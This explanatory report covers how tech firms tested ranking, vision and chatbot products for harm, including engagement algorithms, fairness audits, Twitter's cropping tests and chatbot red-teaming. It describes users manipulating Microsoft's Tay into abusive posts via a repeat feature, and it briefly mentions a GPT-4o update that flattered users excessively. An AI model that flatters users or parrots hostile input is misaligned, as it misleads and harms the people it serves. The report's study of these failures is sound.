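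Facebook rejected the suggestion that it put growth ahead of users' interests. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for people than the alternative. The point about history is fair, but it does not address the staff's narrower finding that the new scoring rewarded angry posts. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, replied more directly to the newspaper's whole series on Facebook. He accused the reporters of selective quotation and argued that some proposed fixes involve trade-offs worse than the problem. The leaked documents are a selection and do not show what share of proposals Facebook accepted,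 but in several cases they show that managers knew a change benefited users and weakened or limited it because it reduced engagement.

### Reported warnings at YouTube

The evidence about YouTube is thinner and relies more on unnamed employees. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that staff had suggested YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its hate speech rules, and that managers had discouraged such ideas while the company tried to increase viewing time. YouTube replied that it had spent the previous two years tackling harmful content and had changed its recommendations.

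That same month Fortune (2019) described two new internal metrics, one for total time on the site and another called "quality watch time". People familiar with the plans said the metrics would also affect search results and advertising. A YouTube spokeswoman said the company had already changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, as measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Covington and Adams's 2016 paper described ranking by expected watch time, so YouTube may have made the change after they wrote it, or may have added satisfaction to a formula that still depended heavily on watch time. Surveys at least provide evidence of viewers' opinions, which watch time can't.

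### Facebook's review of research

Facebook's 2012 study of moods in the News Feed was in form an ordinary A/B test, covering almost 700,000 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, who published it in 2014, randomly showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. The effect was tiny, at about one emotional word in a thousand, but critics objected that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without asking them.

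After the outcry, Facebook required extra scrutiny for research on emotions, studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and collaborations with academics. This added an ethical check to some experiments, but read literally, the requirement would not have covered a routine test of a formula designed to increase comments, even if the formula made people angrier, because the test was not meant to study emotions.

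The study had also shown that Facebook could detect a small emotional effect with its normal experimental tools, so the company could in principle have made the tone of users' posts a guardrail metric for ranking changes. The review process governed which studies staff could run but did not change the metrics for launching a product.

### LinkedIn's inequality measure

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, changed what its analysts looked for in ordinary product tests. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, described how the company calculated the effect of each experiment on inequality between users as well as on the average. They used the Atkinson index, which economists developed to compare distributions of income. For users with metric values x₁ to xₙ, such as minutes or visits, the index is:

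A = 1 − E / m

Here m is the ordinary average, ε (epsilon) expresses how much a decision-maker dislikes inequality, and E = [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)), for any ε other than 1. If every user had the value E, the decision-maker would consider the result as good as the actual unequal distribution. The index is zero when everyone has the same value and rises with inequality.

To find a manager's ε, LinkedIn's researchers asked about a hypothetical site that expects a million visits a week, 95 per cent of them from half of its users. Engineers can reduce that share to 70 per cent, but the total will fall. The researchers asked for the lowest total the manager would accept. By the formula, a manager who would accept no fewer than about 749,000 visits has an ε of 0.5.

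When ε is 0.5, E is the square of the average square root of watch time. In the invented watch-time test, everyone watches 60 minutes under the old model, so the index is zero. Under the new model, nine-tenths of users watch 62 minutes (square root 7.874) and one-tenth watch 48 (square root 6.928). The average square root is 7.779, and its square is 60.52. Dividing that by the mean of 60.6 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an index of about 0.0013.

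Saint-Jacques and colleagues took an increase of 0.01 in the index to mean that a person with the chosen ε would give up 1 per cent of the metric to avoid the added inequality. In the invented test, that person would give up only 0.13 per cent, and the new model brings a gain of 1 per cent, so they would still launch it even though the index shows that the change is uneven. Only someone with an ε above about 3 would prefer the old model. Saint-Jacques and colleagues checked their statistics in simulations with values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99, and a person with any of those values would launch the new model.

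Unlike slicing, the method does not require anyone to name the disadvantaged group in advance. It can flag a gap between people with many professional contacts and people with few, for example, which a test limited to legally protected groups would miss. LinkedIn also estimated each experiment's effect on the whole site, because a feature tested only on active users might narrow the gaps among them while leaving inactive members further behind.

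After more than a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that changes with no effect on average often affected some users considerably. One promotion for a feature did no harm to the rest of the site on average but increased inequality in engagement, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections reduced inequality because they helped the least active members most. Instant notifications of new jobs also reduced it, particularly helping people with weaker professional networks, who were less likely to hear about vacancies from contacts. Teams often had not intended these effects on inequality, whether good or bad.

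LinkedIn's reviewers had no formal veto. Each month a central team picked the experiments that had raised or lowered inequality the most, met the people who had run them and usually recommended a closer investigation if inequality had risen. Like the averages it supplemented, the inequality measure counted engagement as a benefit, so a feature that drew inactive members into compulsive use would reduce inequality and appear to be an improvement.

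### What a short experiment misses

Some faults appear only after a new model has replaced the old one. Zinkevich described a system that ranks each app by its own past record with a given search. It can perform almost identically to the existing system in an A/B test, but once launched it never shows a new app, because a new app has no record. Effects on people can also be slow to appear. Allcott (2019) reported a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being improved, their political views became less polarised, and long afterwards they were still using Facebook less. They also valued Facebook less at the end of the experiment, which suggests that the usual measures overstate how much it benefits its users. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o that had done well in A/B tests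 turned out to flatter people excessively.

A small test also leaves out how publishers react. A newspaper or political party has little reason to write for a new ranking formula that only 1 per cent of users have, but much more reason after a full launch, as the Polish party's shift to negative posts illustrates. The same limit applies to the experiments that Meta, Facebook's parent company, later ran with academics around the 2020 US election. Removing reshares from some users' feeds sharply cut the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. But it had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The results are evidence against a large, quick effect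 of reshares on individual readers, but they do not show what would happen if Facebook removed reshares for everyone and publishers adapted.

A ranking change can also harm people outside the experiment. Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where hate speech had targeted the Rohingya minority. If a ranking change makes violence in a town more likely, residents face the danger whether they have the new version, the old version or no account, so the harm could be enormous even if the two test groups show no difference.

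Very rare harms are difficult to detect even among the users in a test. If a new model raised the yearly rate of a severe outcome such as a suicide attempt from 1 to 2 in every 100,000 users, a year-long test with 200,000 people in each group would produce, on average, two cases under the old model and four under the new one. That difference could easily be due to chance. Across 2 billion users, the same change would mean 20,000 additional cases a year. Most launch tests lasted far less than a year, and a company's logs of clicks and comments would not normally record such an outcome.

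## Testing for unequal errors between groups of people

A group-error test compares the errors that one version of a product makes for different groups of people, whereas an A/B test compares two versions of the product. Engineers can run a group-error test before any user sees the product. For most products, the test needs examples labeled with both the right answer and each person's group.

### Error rates and selection rates

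A disaggregated error rate is an error rate calculated separately for each group. For a group g:

error rate(g) = wrong results for members of g / all results for members of g

Engineers often separate the two ways of being wrong. A filter for abusive comments can remove a harmless comment, which is a false positive, or leave an abusive one, which is a false negative:

false positive rate(g) = harmless comments from g that the filter removes / all harmless comments from g

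false negative rate(g) = abusive comments from g that the filter leaves / all abusive comments from g

Demographic parity ignores whether a result is right and looks only at how often the system selects members of each group. It holds when

P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = b)

where R = 1 means that the system selects a person and A is the person's group. Analysts usually allow some slack, written ε, and report a disparity when the lower rate divided by the higher one is 1 − ε or less.

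A system can satisfy demographic parity and still make very unequal errors. Suppose two groups each post 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive, and a filter removes 100 comments from each group. In the first group it removes exactly the abusive comments, but in the second it removes 100 harmless comments and leaves all the abusive ones. Both selection rates are 10 per cent, so parity holds, but the second group has a false positive rate of about 11 per cent and a false negative rate of 100 per cent. Error rates are more informative here because there is a correct decision for each comment. For some products, such as software that decides which of two people to show in a cropped photograph, there is no correct decision, so selection rates are the main thing left to measure.

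### Google Photos

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015, with a feature that labelled the people, animals and objects in users' pictures to make them searchable. At the end of June, the software developer Jacky Alcine posted a screenshot showing that the app had labelled pictures of a friend as "gorillas". Alcine and his friend are both Black, and racists have used the comparison as an insult for centuries. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label.

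Most of what outsiders know about Google's prelaunch testing of the feature comes from two former employees who had worked on the technology. They told The New York Times, in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), that the training data included too few photos of Black people. They also said Google missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch. However, testing with employees' own photos reveals little about how a feature will work for users unlike them.

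Not everyone accepted the explanation about data. In *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent*, Alcine (2025) recalled that some public figures had defended Google by saying it had taken care to include "diverse people" in its photo collection. Both accounts could be true, since a collection can include Black people and still have too few of them. Alcine argued that old assumptions about technology can recur even when there is enough data to satisfy internal quality checks.

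Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, said the company had also had problems with "people of all races being labelled as dogs", according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). Google gave no rates, so it is unclear whether the app mistook Black people for animals more often than white people. Even equal rates would not have shown that the errors were equally serious, because a white person labelled "dog" and a Black person labelled "gorilla" each count as one mistake. To catch mistakes like the "gorilla" label, somebody has to decide in advance which ones are intolerable and test for them.

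Such mistakes may also be too rare for an ordinary test set to reveal. If an app made this mistake in 1 of every 100,000 photos of Black people, a test on 10,000 such photos would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases. A billion such photos would contain about 10,000.

Blocking the label cut Google's false positive rate for "gorilla" to zero but raised the false negative rate to 100 per cent, because the app could no longer find real gorillas. Wired tested the app on 40,000 images for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it blocked all four terms. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked then, but they failed when The New York Times ran a similar test in 2023, so Google had apparently widened the block. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates.

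A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, agreed with removing the gorilla label "at least for a while", since people rarely need it. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, asked how anyone could trust the software in other situations if such problems remained unsolved. He suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared the consequences of another mistake. The block is a reasonable protection and inconveniences few people, but it also prevents users from checking whether the underlying model has improved.

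Google Photos may still block other searches. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported a user's complaint that searching the app for "cannabis" found nothing, although searching for "hemp" brought up the pictures.

Some years after the Photos failure, Google seems to have caught a similar fault before release. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that Google's Nest home-security camera had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company rushed to fix the problem before the product reached users. Reports of testing that caught unequal errors between groups are rare, and this one relies on a single unnamed source.

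### Gender Shades

One user's photographs exposed the fault in Google Photos. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, to find out how common such faults were in commercial products. Each service guessed from a picture of a face whether the person was male or female. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, so Gebru worked for one of the companies they were auditing.

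The standard test sets were poor measures of how well such software worked for different groups. Facebook's researchers had reported 97.35 per cent accuracy on a well-known collection of celebrity faces without breaking the figure down by race or gender. An earlier study estimated that 77.5 per cent of the people in that collection were male and 83.5 per cent were white. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women.

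Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differed in skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and include people who look very different.

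All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The portraits were posed and steadily lit, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain the errors. Measuring by skin type alone or by gender alone would have understated the problem, because each average would have combined darker-skinned women with people for whom the software did better.

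The researchers sent their results to each company in December 2017 without naming the others, and published them with names in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits, which nobody had shared with the companies. All three companies had released new versions by then. The gap in the table is the difference between a service's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

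| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Days until new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 66 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 189 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 190 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM halved its gap in error rates in just over two months, which suggests that it had been held back more by not measuring the gap than by being unable to reduce it.

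The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's system misclassified 8.66 per cent of all faces and 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women. Kairos's system misclassified 6.60 per cent of all faces and 22.50 per cent of darker-skinned women. These results fit the idea that being named publicly pushed the other three companies to act, but they do not prove it. Without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, it is impossible to tell whether they had also improved.

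A product's overall error rate can depend heavily on who is in the test set. Darker-skinned women were 21.3 per cent of the parliamentarians in the test set but accounted for about three-quarters of Amazon's errors. The error rate for everyone else was about 2.5 per cent. If the same rates applied to a collection like IJB-A, with 4.4 per cent darker-skinned women, Amazon's overall error rate would fall from 8.66 to less than 4 per cent, although the software would be no more accurate for any group.

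Both audits counted errors only among faces that the software had detected, so failing to detect a dark-skinned face did not count as an error. They tested whether the software could guess a person's gender, not whether it could recognise who the person was, and they used only the two gender labels that the companies offered.

### Facebook's and Google's internal tools

In 2017, *The ML Test Score* recommended that Google teams check for differences between user groups, and Google and Facebook soon built software to make such checks easier. Facebook launched Fairness Flow in 2018. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) describes a software library that takes a model's predictions, the correct labels and each person's group, such as gender or age. It calculates the model's performance for each group and shows how statistically confident a team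 can be in the results. It also counts the examples from each group, since a team can conclude little about a group with few examples.

Fairness Flow can also check the people who supply the labels. If labellers wrongly mark many harmless posts from one group as abusive, those posts may be harder to judge, or the labellers may be applying a stricter standard to them. The tool compares their labels with experts' labels and separately estimates how hard the posts are to judge and how strict the labellers are.

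Facebook called Fairness Flow a diagnostic tool that could not resolve fairness concerns on its own. It could not analyse every type of model, and product teams decided which measurements suited their product. Laura Murphy and Megan Cacace, lawyers Facebook had commissioned to carry out a civil rights audit, reported in 2020 that the tool was still in a pilot stage and that the teams with access used it voluntarily. According to VentureBeat, they said such processes "must be mandatory (not voluntary) and companywide". Almost nine months later, Facebook still described using the tool as encouraged but "currently optional". The company said it aimed to require full fairness assessments eventually, but first needed tools and guidelines that suited its many kinds of product.

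Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London told VentureBeat that "garbage in, garbage out" still applied, because Facebook's tool could only show that a model's output matched the data Facebook had given it, even if that data was flawed. The check on labellers partly answers this objection, but it depends on the experts being right. Os Keyes of the University of Washington asked where those experts came from and doubted that the tool could handle people who belong to several groups at once. Gender Shades had found its highest error rates for one such combination of groups.

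Making the test optional is a weakness, however good its statistics, because teams can skip it if they expect a bad result or have never thought about differences between groups. Instagram, which Facebook owns, was more systematic and planned to attach a model card with a Fairness Flow assessment to each of its models by the end of 2022.

Google released Fairness Indicators in late 2019. The tool calculates false positive and false negative rates for each group and compares them with those of a baseline group (Xu and Doshi, 2019). It adds confidence intervals, so that engineers can tell a real gap from chance, and repeats the comparison at different thresholds. A comment filter, for example, gives each comment a score and removes those above a threshold. Two groups may have similar error rates at one threshold and very different rates at another.

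Xu and Doshi's case study used a public collection of comments with which Jigsaw, a Google unit, had trained software to recognise abuse. They measured how often a model flagged harmless comments containing words for gender identities. If a filter often makes this mistake, it silences people who are only describing themselves. Xu and Doshi warned that good results on every slice of the data do not prove a system fair.

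By 2020, two dozen product pipelines inside Google used the tool, including some at YouTube, Jigsaw and Google Cloud, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Google did not say how many pipelines it had in total, or whether a bad result could hold back a release. The same update reported that the company had tested Face Match, which recognises members of a household on the Nest Hub Max, for gender and skin-tone bias in several rounds, and had run extensive fairness tests on its celebrity recognition tool. It gave no error rates for either product.

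### Twitter's cropping test

The best-documented case comes from Twitter, which published the design of its original test and later a much larger repeat. In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop the photographs in people's timelines, so that pictures would be a consistent size and users could see more posts at a glance. Engineers had trained the model on records of where people look in pictures. It divided a photograph into a grid and gave each point a saliency score, an estimate of how likely it was to attract attention. The software then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point, or around the centre if the scores on the left and right were nearly symmetrical.

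Before launch, Twitter tested whether its image-cropping model preferred some groups of people to others. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), in each trial staff put two faces into one image in random order, ran the model and noted which face contained the highest-scoring point. They compared white people with Black, Indian and Asian people, and men with women, using 200 trials for each pair of groups, and found no bias. Twitter did not say who reviewed the result or whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

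In September 2020 users began posting examples in which Twitter's image crop showed a white person and cut out a Black one. Others complained that it showed women's bodies instead of their heads. One user pointed out that a few striking pictures cannot establish a general preference, and another ran 92 trials with a standard set of faces. Twitter said its own analyses had still shown no racial or gender bias, but admitted it should have published the original test at the time so that outsiders could repeat it.

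Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected pictures of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group, and sorted them into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared every pair of groups by drawing 10,000 random pairs of pictures. A model without bias would select each group's picture about half the time.

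It preferred women to men 58 per cent of the time and white people to Black people 54 per cent of the time. The largest difference was between white women and Black men, with white women preferred 63.5 per cent of the time. Results from 10,000 pairs are accurate to within about 1 percentage point, so chance can't explain any of these gaps. That margin applies only to this collection of pictures. The collection included just 213 white women, so each of their pictures appeared in about 47 comparisons, and different pictures might have given different rates.

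Whether such gaps violate demographic parity depends on ε, the amount of difference allowed. With ε at 0.2, the race result passes because its ratio is 0.85 (46 divided by 54). The gender result fails at 0.72, and the comparison of white women with Black men fails by a wider margin at 0.57. Yee and colleagues did not set a value for ε in their definition, and they treated any rate above 51 per cent as significant evidence of a preference.

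### What 200 trials could detect

The original test was probably too small to find the racial preference. Even if a model has no preference, the share of trials that one group wins varies by chance. With 200 trials, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A result is conventionally significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent, which here means about 7 points, so one group would have to win about 114 of the 200 trials.

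A model that really prefers white faces 54 per cent of the time would give them 108 wins in an average test. They would reach 114 in only about one test in five. In the other four, Twitter would report no significant bias. The chance of detecting a preference of a given size is called the power of a test, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. The number of trials required for that is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) / 0.04]² ≈ 1,220

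In this formula, 0.04 is the preference to be detected, and 0.84 is the number of standard errors for 80 per cent power. Twitter would therefore have needed about 1,200 trials, six times as many as it ran. The next table repeats the calculation for the other preferences found in 2021, including two whose rates come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

| Comparison | Rate found in 2021 | Chance that 200 trials detect it | Trials needed for 80% power |
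|---|---|---|---|
| White men over Black men | 52% | 9% | 4,900 |
| White people over Black people | 54% | 20% | 1,200 |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 51% | 400 |
| Women over men | 58% | 62% | 300 |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 97% | 100 |

Two hundred trials would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the preference for white women over Black men, but Twitter's original test examined race and gender separately and did not include that comparison. Choosing better groups could have improved the test as much as using a larger sample.

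All these figures depend on the assumptions that the pictures in the original test had the same underlying rates as those in 2021 and that Twitter judged significance in the usual way. Twitter published neither the pictures nor the original results. The first assumption is doubtful because the model's preference depended on the pictures. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. In the user's 92 trials, the backgrounds were white and the model favoured Black people. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph on its own instead of placing two side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, although the preference for women remained. They considered contrast a plausible but unproven cause, and stressed that it would not excuse the result.

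There is another reason to doubt that the small sample explains everything. In a side analysis with fewer pictures, the model preferred Asian to white people about 60 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points. A test with 200 trials should detect a preference that large about four times in five. If the 2021 rates had applied to the original pictures, the chance that the Black–white, Asian–white and gender comparisons would all have passed is about 6 per cent, or 18 per cent if the true Asian–white rate was 56 per cent. So the original pictures may have produced smaller preferences, or Twitter may have used a more lenient standard.

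Even so, the original test could not have shown that the model treated the groups equally. If each group had won 100 of the 200 trials, the result would still have been compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 57 per cent. Under a stricter rule, engineers would have to show that any preference is small, for example by showing that the whole range of plausible rates lies between 48 and 52 per cent. That takes at least 2,400 trials even if the groups tie. Running more trials would have been easy, since each one required only a pair of existing photographs and some computing time.

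### Choosing a single point

Part of the problem was how Twitter used the scores. In a photograph of several people, the model often gave their faces nearly equal scores, but the software always cropped around the highest-scoring face. Yee and colleagues called the resulting distortion argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the option with the largest value.

If one face in a photograph scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the model barely distinguishes them, yet every crop shows the first face. A thousand people who upload the same photograph all get the same crop, and popular accounts can spread it to millions more. Viewers never see the alternative and may assume the chosen person is the important one. If the software picked a face at random in proportion to the scores, the second person would appear 49 per cent of the time. Yee and colleagues did not measure how much this effect added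 on the site and left that to later work.

With random selection, users could not predict how their pictures would look. Averaging the highest-scoring points isn't much better, because when one person is on the left and another is on the right, the crop may centre on the empty space between them.

### Why parity was the wrong test

A cropping algorithm that chose between two people by coin toss would satisfy demographic parity, but it would regularly cut out the person the photographer wanted to show. Yee and colleagues argued that equal rates could not make the product acceptable, because the harm depended on what a picture meant, and the model had no access to that. In their example, a photograph shows a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person, and cropping it to only one of them carries a different meaning if the picture is about software engineers than if it is about criminals. Counting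 who appears would not capture this difference.

They reached a similar conclusion when they checked the complaint about women's bodies. They ran the model on 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and in each set it centred at most three crops somewhere other than the head. For both men and women, those few crops centred on things such as the number on a sports shirt. By this measure, the model did not tend to focus on women's bodies. But a crop that shows a woman's torso without her head can still demean her, and a viewer does not know that the model centred it on a shirt number.

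They objected most to the assumption that every photograph has a best crop that a model can predict from eye movements. Parity tests rest on that assumption and measure only whether the software treats groups equally. If people should decide how they appear in their own posts, a model that treats groups more equally does not solve the problem.

The researchers therefore recommended replacing the crop with an option that gave users more control. Users could choose from several suggested points or mark the centre themselves, but either would add work to every post. Showing the whole picture requires no model and no extra work, although very long or wide photographs become small and hard to read.

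Twitter began testing uncropped photographs of standard proportions in its phone apps in March 2021. It released the change to everyone that May, with a preview of how a post would look. Explaining the decision, Twitter wrote that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". In October 2020, when it still reported finding no bias, it had promised to rely less on its cropping model, so users' complaints had begun to change the product before the larger test was finished.

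## Adversarial testing of chatbots and text suggestions

Group-error tests use photographs and comments like those ordinary users upload. Chatbots also attract people who want them to say something vile, so a firm needs testers who imitate those people.

### Three practices with one name

Developers now use the word "red-teaming" for three practices that arose separately. One is security testing, the source of the name, in which a "red team" of specialists plays the attacker. The team may try to steal data from the servers around a model, or disguise an input so that the model misreads it. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. According to its own later account, the team at first concentrated on conventional security flaws and ways to fool classifiers, and began testing for harmful chatbot replies as generative models spread.

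Employees also searched unreleased products for offensive or embarrassing output. An innocent question can trigger such output, even with no attacker involved. These searches usually produce a list of problems for the product team to fix.

Researchers later began paying members of the public to provoke chatbots, labelling every reply and counting the bad ones. This gives a rate of bad replies, which a firm can compare between versions or set a limit on. A chatbot can do well in a security test and badly in this kind of test, because it can insult a user without anyone breaking into the system.

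### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), written by Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, appeared two days later and explained what had gone wrong. Before launch, the developers had built in "a lot of filtering", studied how diverse groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. They opened it to Twitter once they were comfortable with the results. Within 24 hours, a group of users mounted what Lee called a coordinated attack, Tay posted racist and otherwise abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

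Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain the oversight. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020), a case study that relies heavily on press reports, gives the usual explanation. Tay had a feature that made it repeat what a user told it to, and according to Rivas and colleagues, it also learned from those phrases and had no filter on what it learned. Lee's mention of filtering does not necessarily contradict this, since a filter can check what a bot posts without checking what it learns.

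If this account is right, more user studies of the same kind probably would not have helped. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which suggests that the developers mostly imagined users who wanted one. A single tester told to embarrass Microsoft might have found the repeating feature in an afternoon. Hostile users on Twitter could also copy one another, so once one person found a weakness, hundreds could use it.

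The developers also expected Tay to improve through contact with the public, so their tests before launch could not cover how it would behave after learning from strangers. By then it was also posting too quickly for anyone to check. Rivas and colleagues report more than 96,000 tweets in sixteen hours, or about 100 a minute.

Abuse of chatbots was a familiar problem before Tay. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a Facebook paper, cites studies from 2005 and 2008 suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse. In another study, published the year before Tay's launch, people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person. Microsoft had good reason to expect people to look for ways to misuse Tay, though it may not have been able to foresee the particular trick they used.

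Lee argued that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. This is partly right, because people keep finding new ways to provoke a chatbot after developers block the old ones. But it does not explain why Microsoft had to begin with all of Twitter. A canary release to a few thousand accounts would have limited the damage, but would also have given Tay less to learn from.

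A week after the withdrawal, on 30 March, the developers accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. According to Rivas and colleagues, it repeatedly posted the same message, which reached more than 200,000 people's feeds.

### Why XiaoIce was a poor guide

Microsoft had a reason to be confident because XiaoIce, its companion chatbot in China, had about 40 million users by then and, according to Lee, had delighted them. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether such a bot would be as captivating "in a radically different cultural environment".

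Vanian argued that the Chinese internet had protected XiaoIce, because the bot learned from language on a heavily censored web and the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to corrupt it. Microsoft did not confirm this journalist's inference, but it fits what people used XiaoIce for. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to the bot after losing a job or having their heart broken. Someone who wants comfort from a bot has no interest in making it abusive. Tay's replies also appeared in public, so anyone who provoked a shocking one had an audience.

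XiaoIce's record was therefore good evidence that people would enjoy talking to a chatbot, but it had probably faced few attacks, so its record was weak evidence that a chatbot could withstand one. Giving Tay equally clean language to learn from might not have solved the problem either. Xu and colleagues pointed out that training a model only on polite conversation does not prepare it to answer hostile messages, because the training data contains none. Their own models also often copied what the user had just written, which is dangerous when the user is being offensive.

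### Two Google products

Google found some faults in its language products before the public did. Before Google Assistant launched in 2016, a group of employees tested whether it could handle questions about race and gender. They found 28 problems, as Abril (2019) reported in *How This Google Team Is Trying to Make the Company's Products More Inclusive*. The assistant did not understand the significance of Black History Month, sometimes assumed that doctors were men, and responded poorly to a user who was coming out as gay for the first time.

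None of these problems requires a malicious user. Google found them by asking people to raise subjects that the developers might not have thought of. Abril did not report how many of the 28 Google fixed before launch. According to Abril, the product inclusion team that ran such tests started as a side project in 2017, so the Assistant exercise seems to have taken place before the team formally existed.

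By 2019 the team had four members but had recruited thousands of employees as testers. The testing could provide evidence for a launch review, but the testers could not hold back a product, and product managers decided for themselves whether to take the team's advice. One manager who had trained with the team told Abril that if there were five things to do, "my ask is to do at least one". Erica Joy Baker, a former Google engineer, said the company needed somebody with enough standing to insist that teams deal with such problems.

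Smart Compose is a Gmail feature that finishes sentences as people type. In January 2018, four months before its launch, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and the software suggested asking whether the recipient wanted to meet "him". According to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters story published by Global News, the team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none proved free of bias or worth using. The team then stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns, and Google applied the same ban to Smart Reply.

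The ban affected fewer than 1 per cent of the cases where Smart Compose would have made a suggestion. As with the blocked "gorilla" label in Google Photos, the engineers removed an output because they could not make it reliable, but this time they did so before launch. This remedy suits text suggestions particularly well because the software can suggest nothing and let the person keep typing, whereas a chatbot has to reply.

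Finding the fault also took some luck, since it depended on one scientist happening to write about an investor. Google had more organised checks too. Its AI ethics team developed tests for bias, and workers outside the United States looked for local cultural problems. A spam and abuse team tried to think like hackers or journalists and looked for what Gmail's product manager, Paul Lambert, called "juicy" gaffes. This work was quite similar to later red-teaming. Google published no count of what the team found.

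### Amazon's contest bots

From 2016, Amazon tested chatbots on its own customers through the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built "socialbots" for open-ended conversation. A customer who said "let's chat" to an Alexa speaker reached one of the bots at random.

Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), the Amazon staff who ran the contest, described the first year's preparations in *Conversational AI*. Each bot had to pass certification as an Alexa app, and Amazon employees tried the bots before customers could. Before the public launch in May 2017, Amazon also gave the teams report cards on how well each bot handled profanity, controversial remarks and other inappropriate exchanges. Ram and colleagues listed the report cards among the support they gave to teams and mentioned no required score.

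Amazon put more weight on monitoring the universities' chatbots after launch. It scanned their conversations, initially with a list of banned words, and switched off any bot that gave an offensive reply. The bot stayed offline for at least six hours, and its team could reactivate it after fixing the problem. Customers heard beforehand that they would be talking to a test version of a university's bot. Ram and colleagues reported that offensive replies remained infrequent over more than 40,000 hours of conversation.

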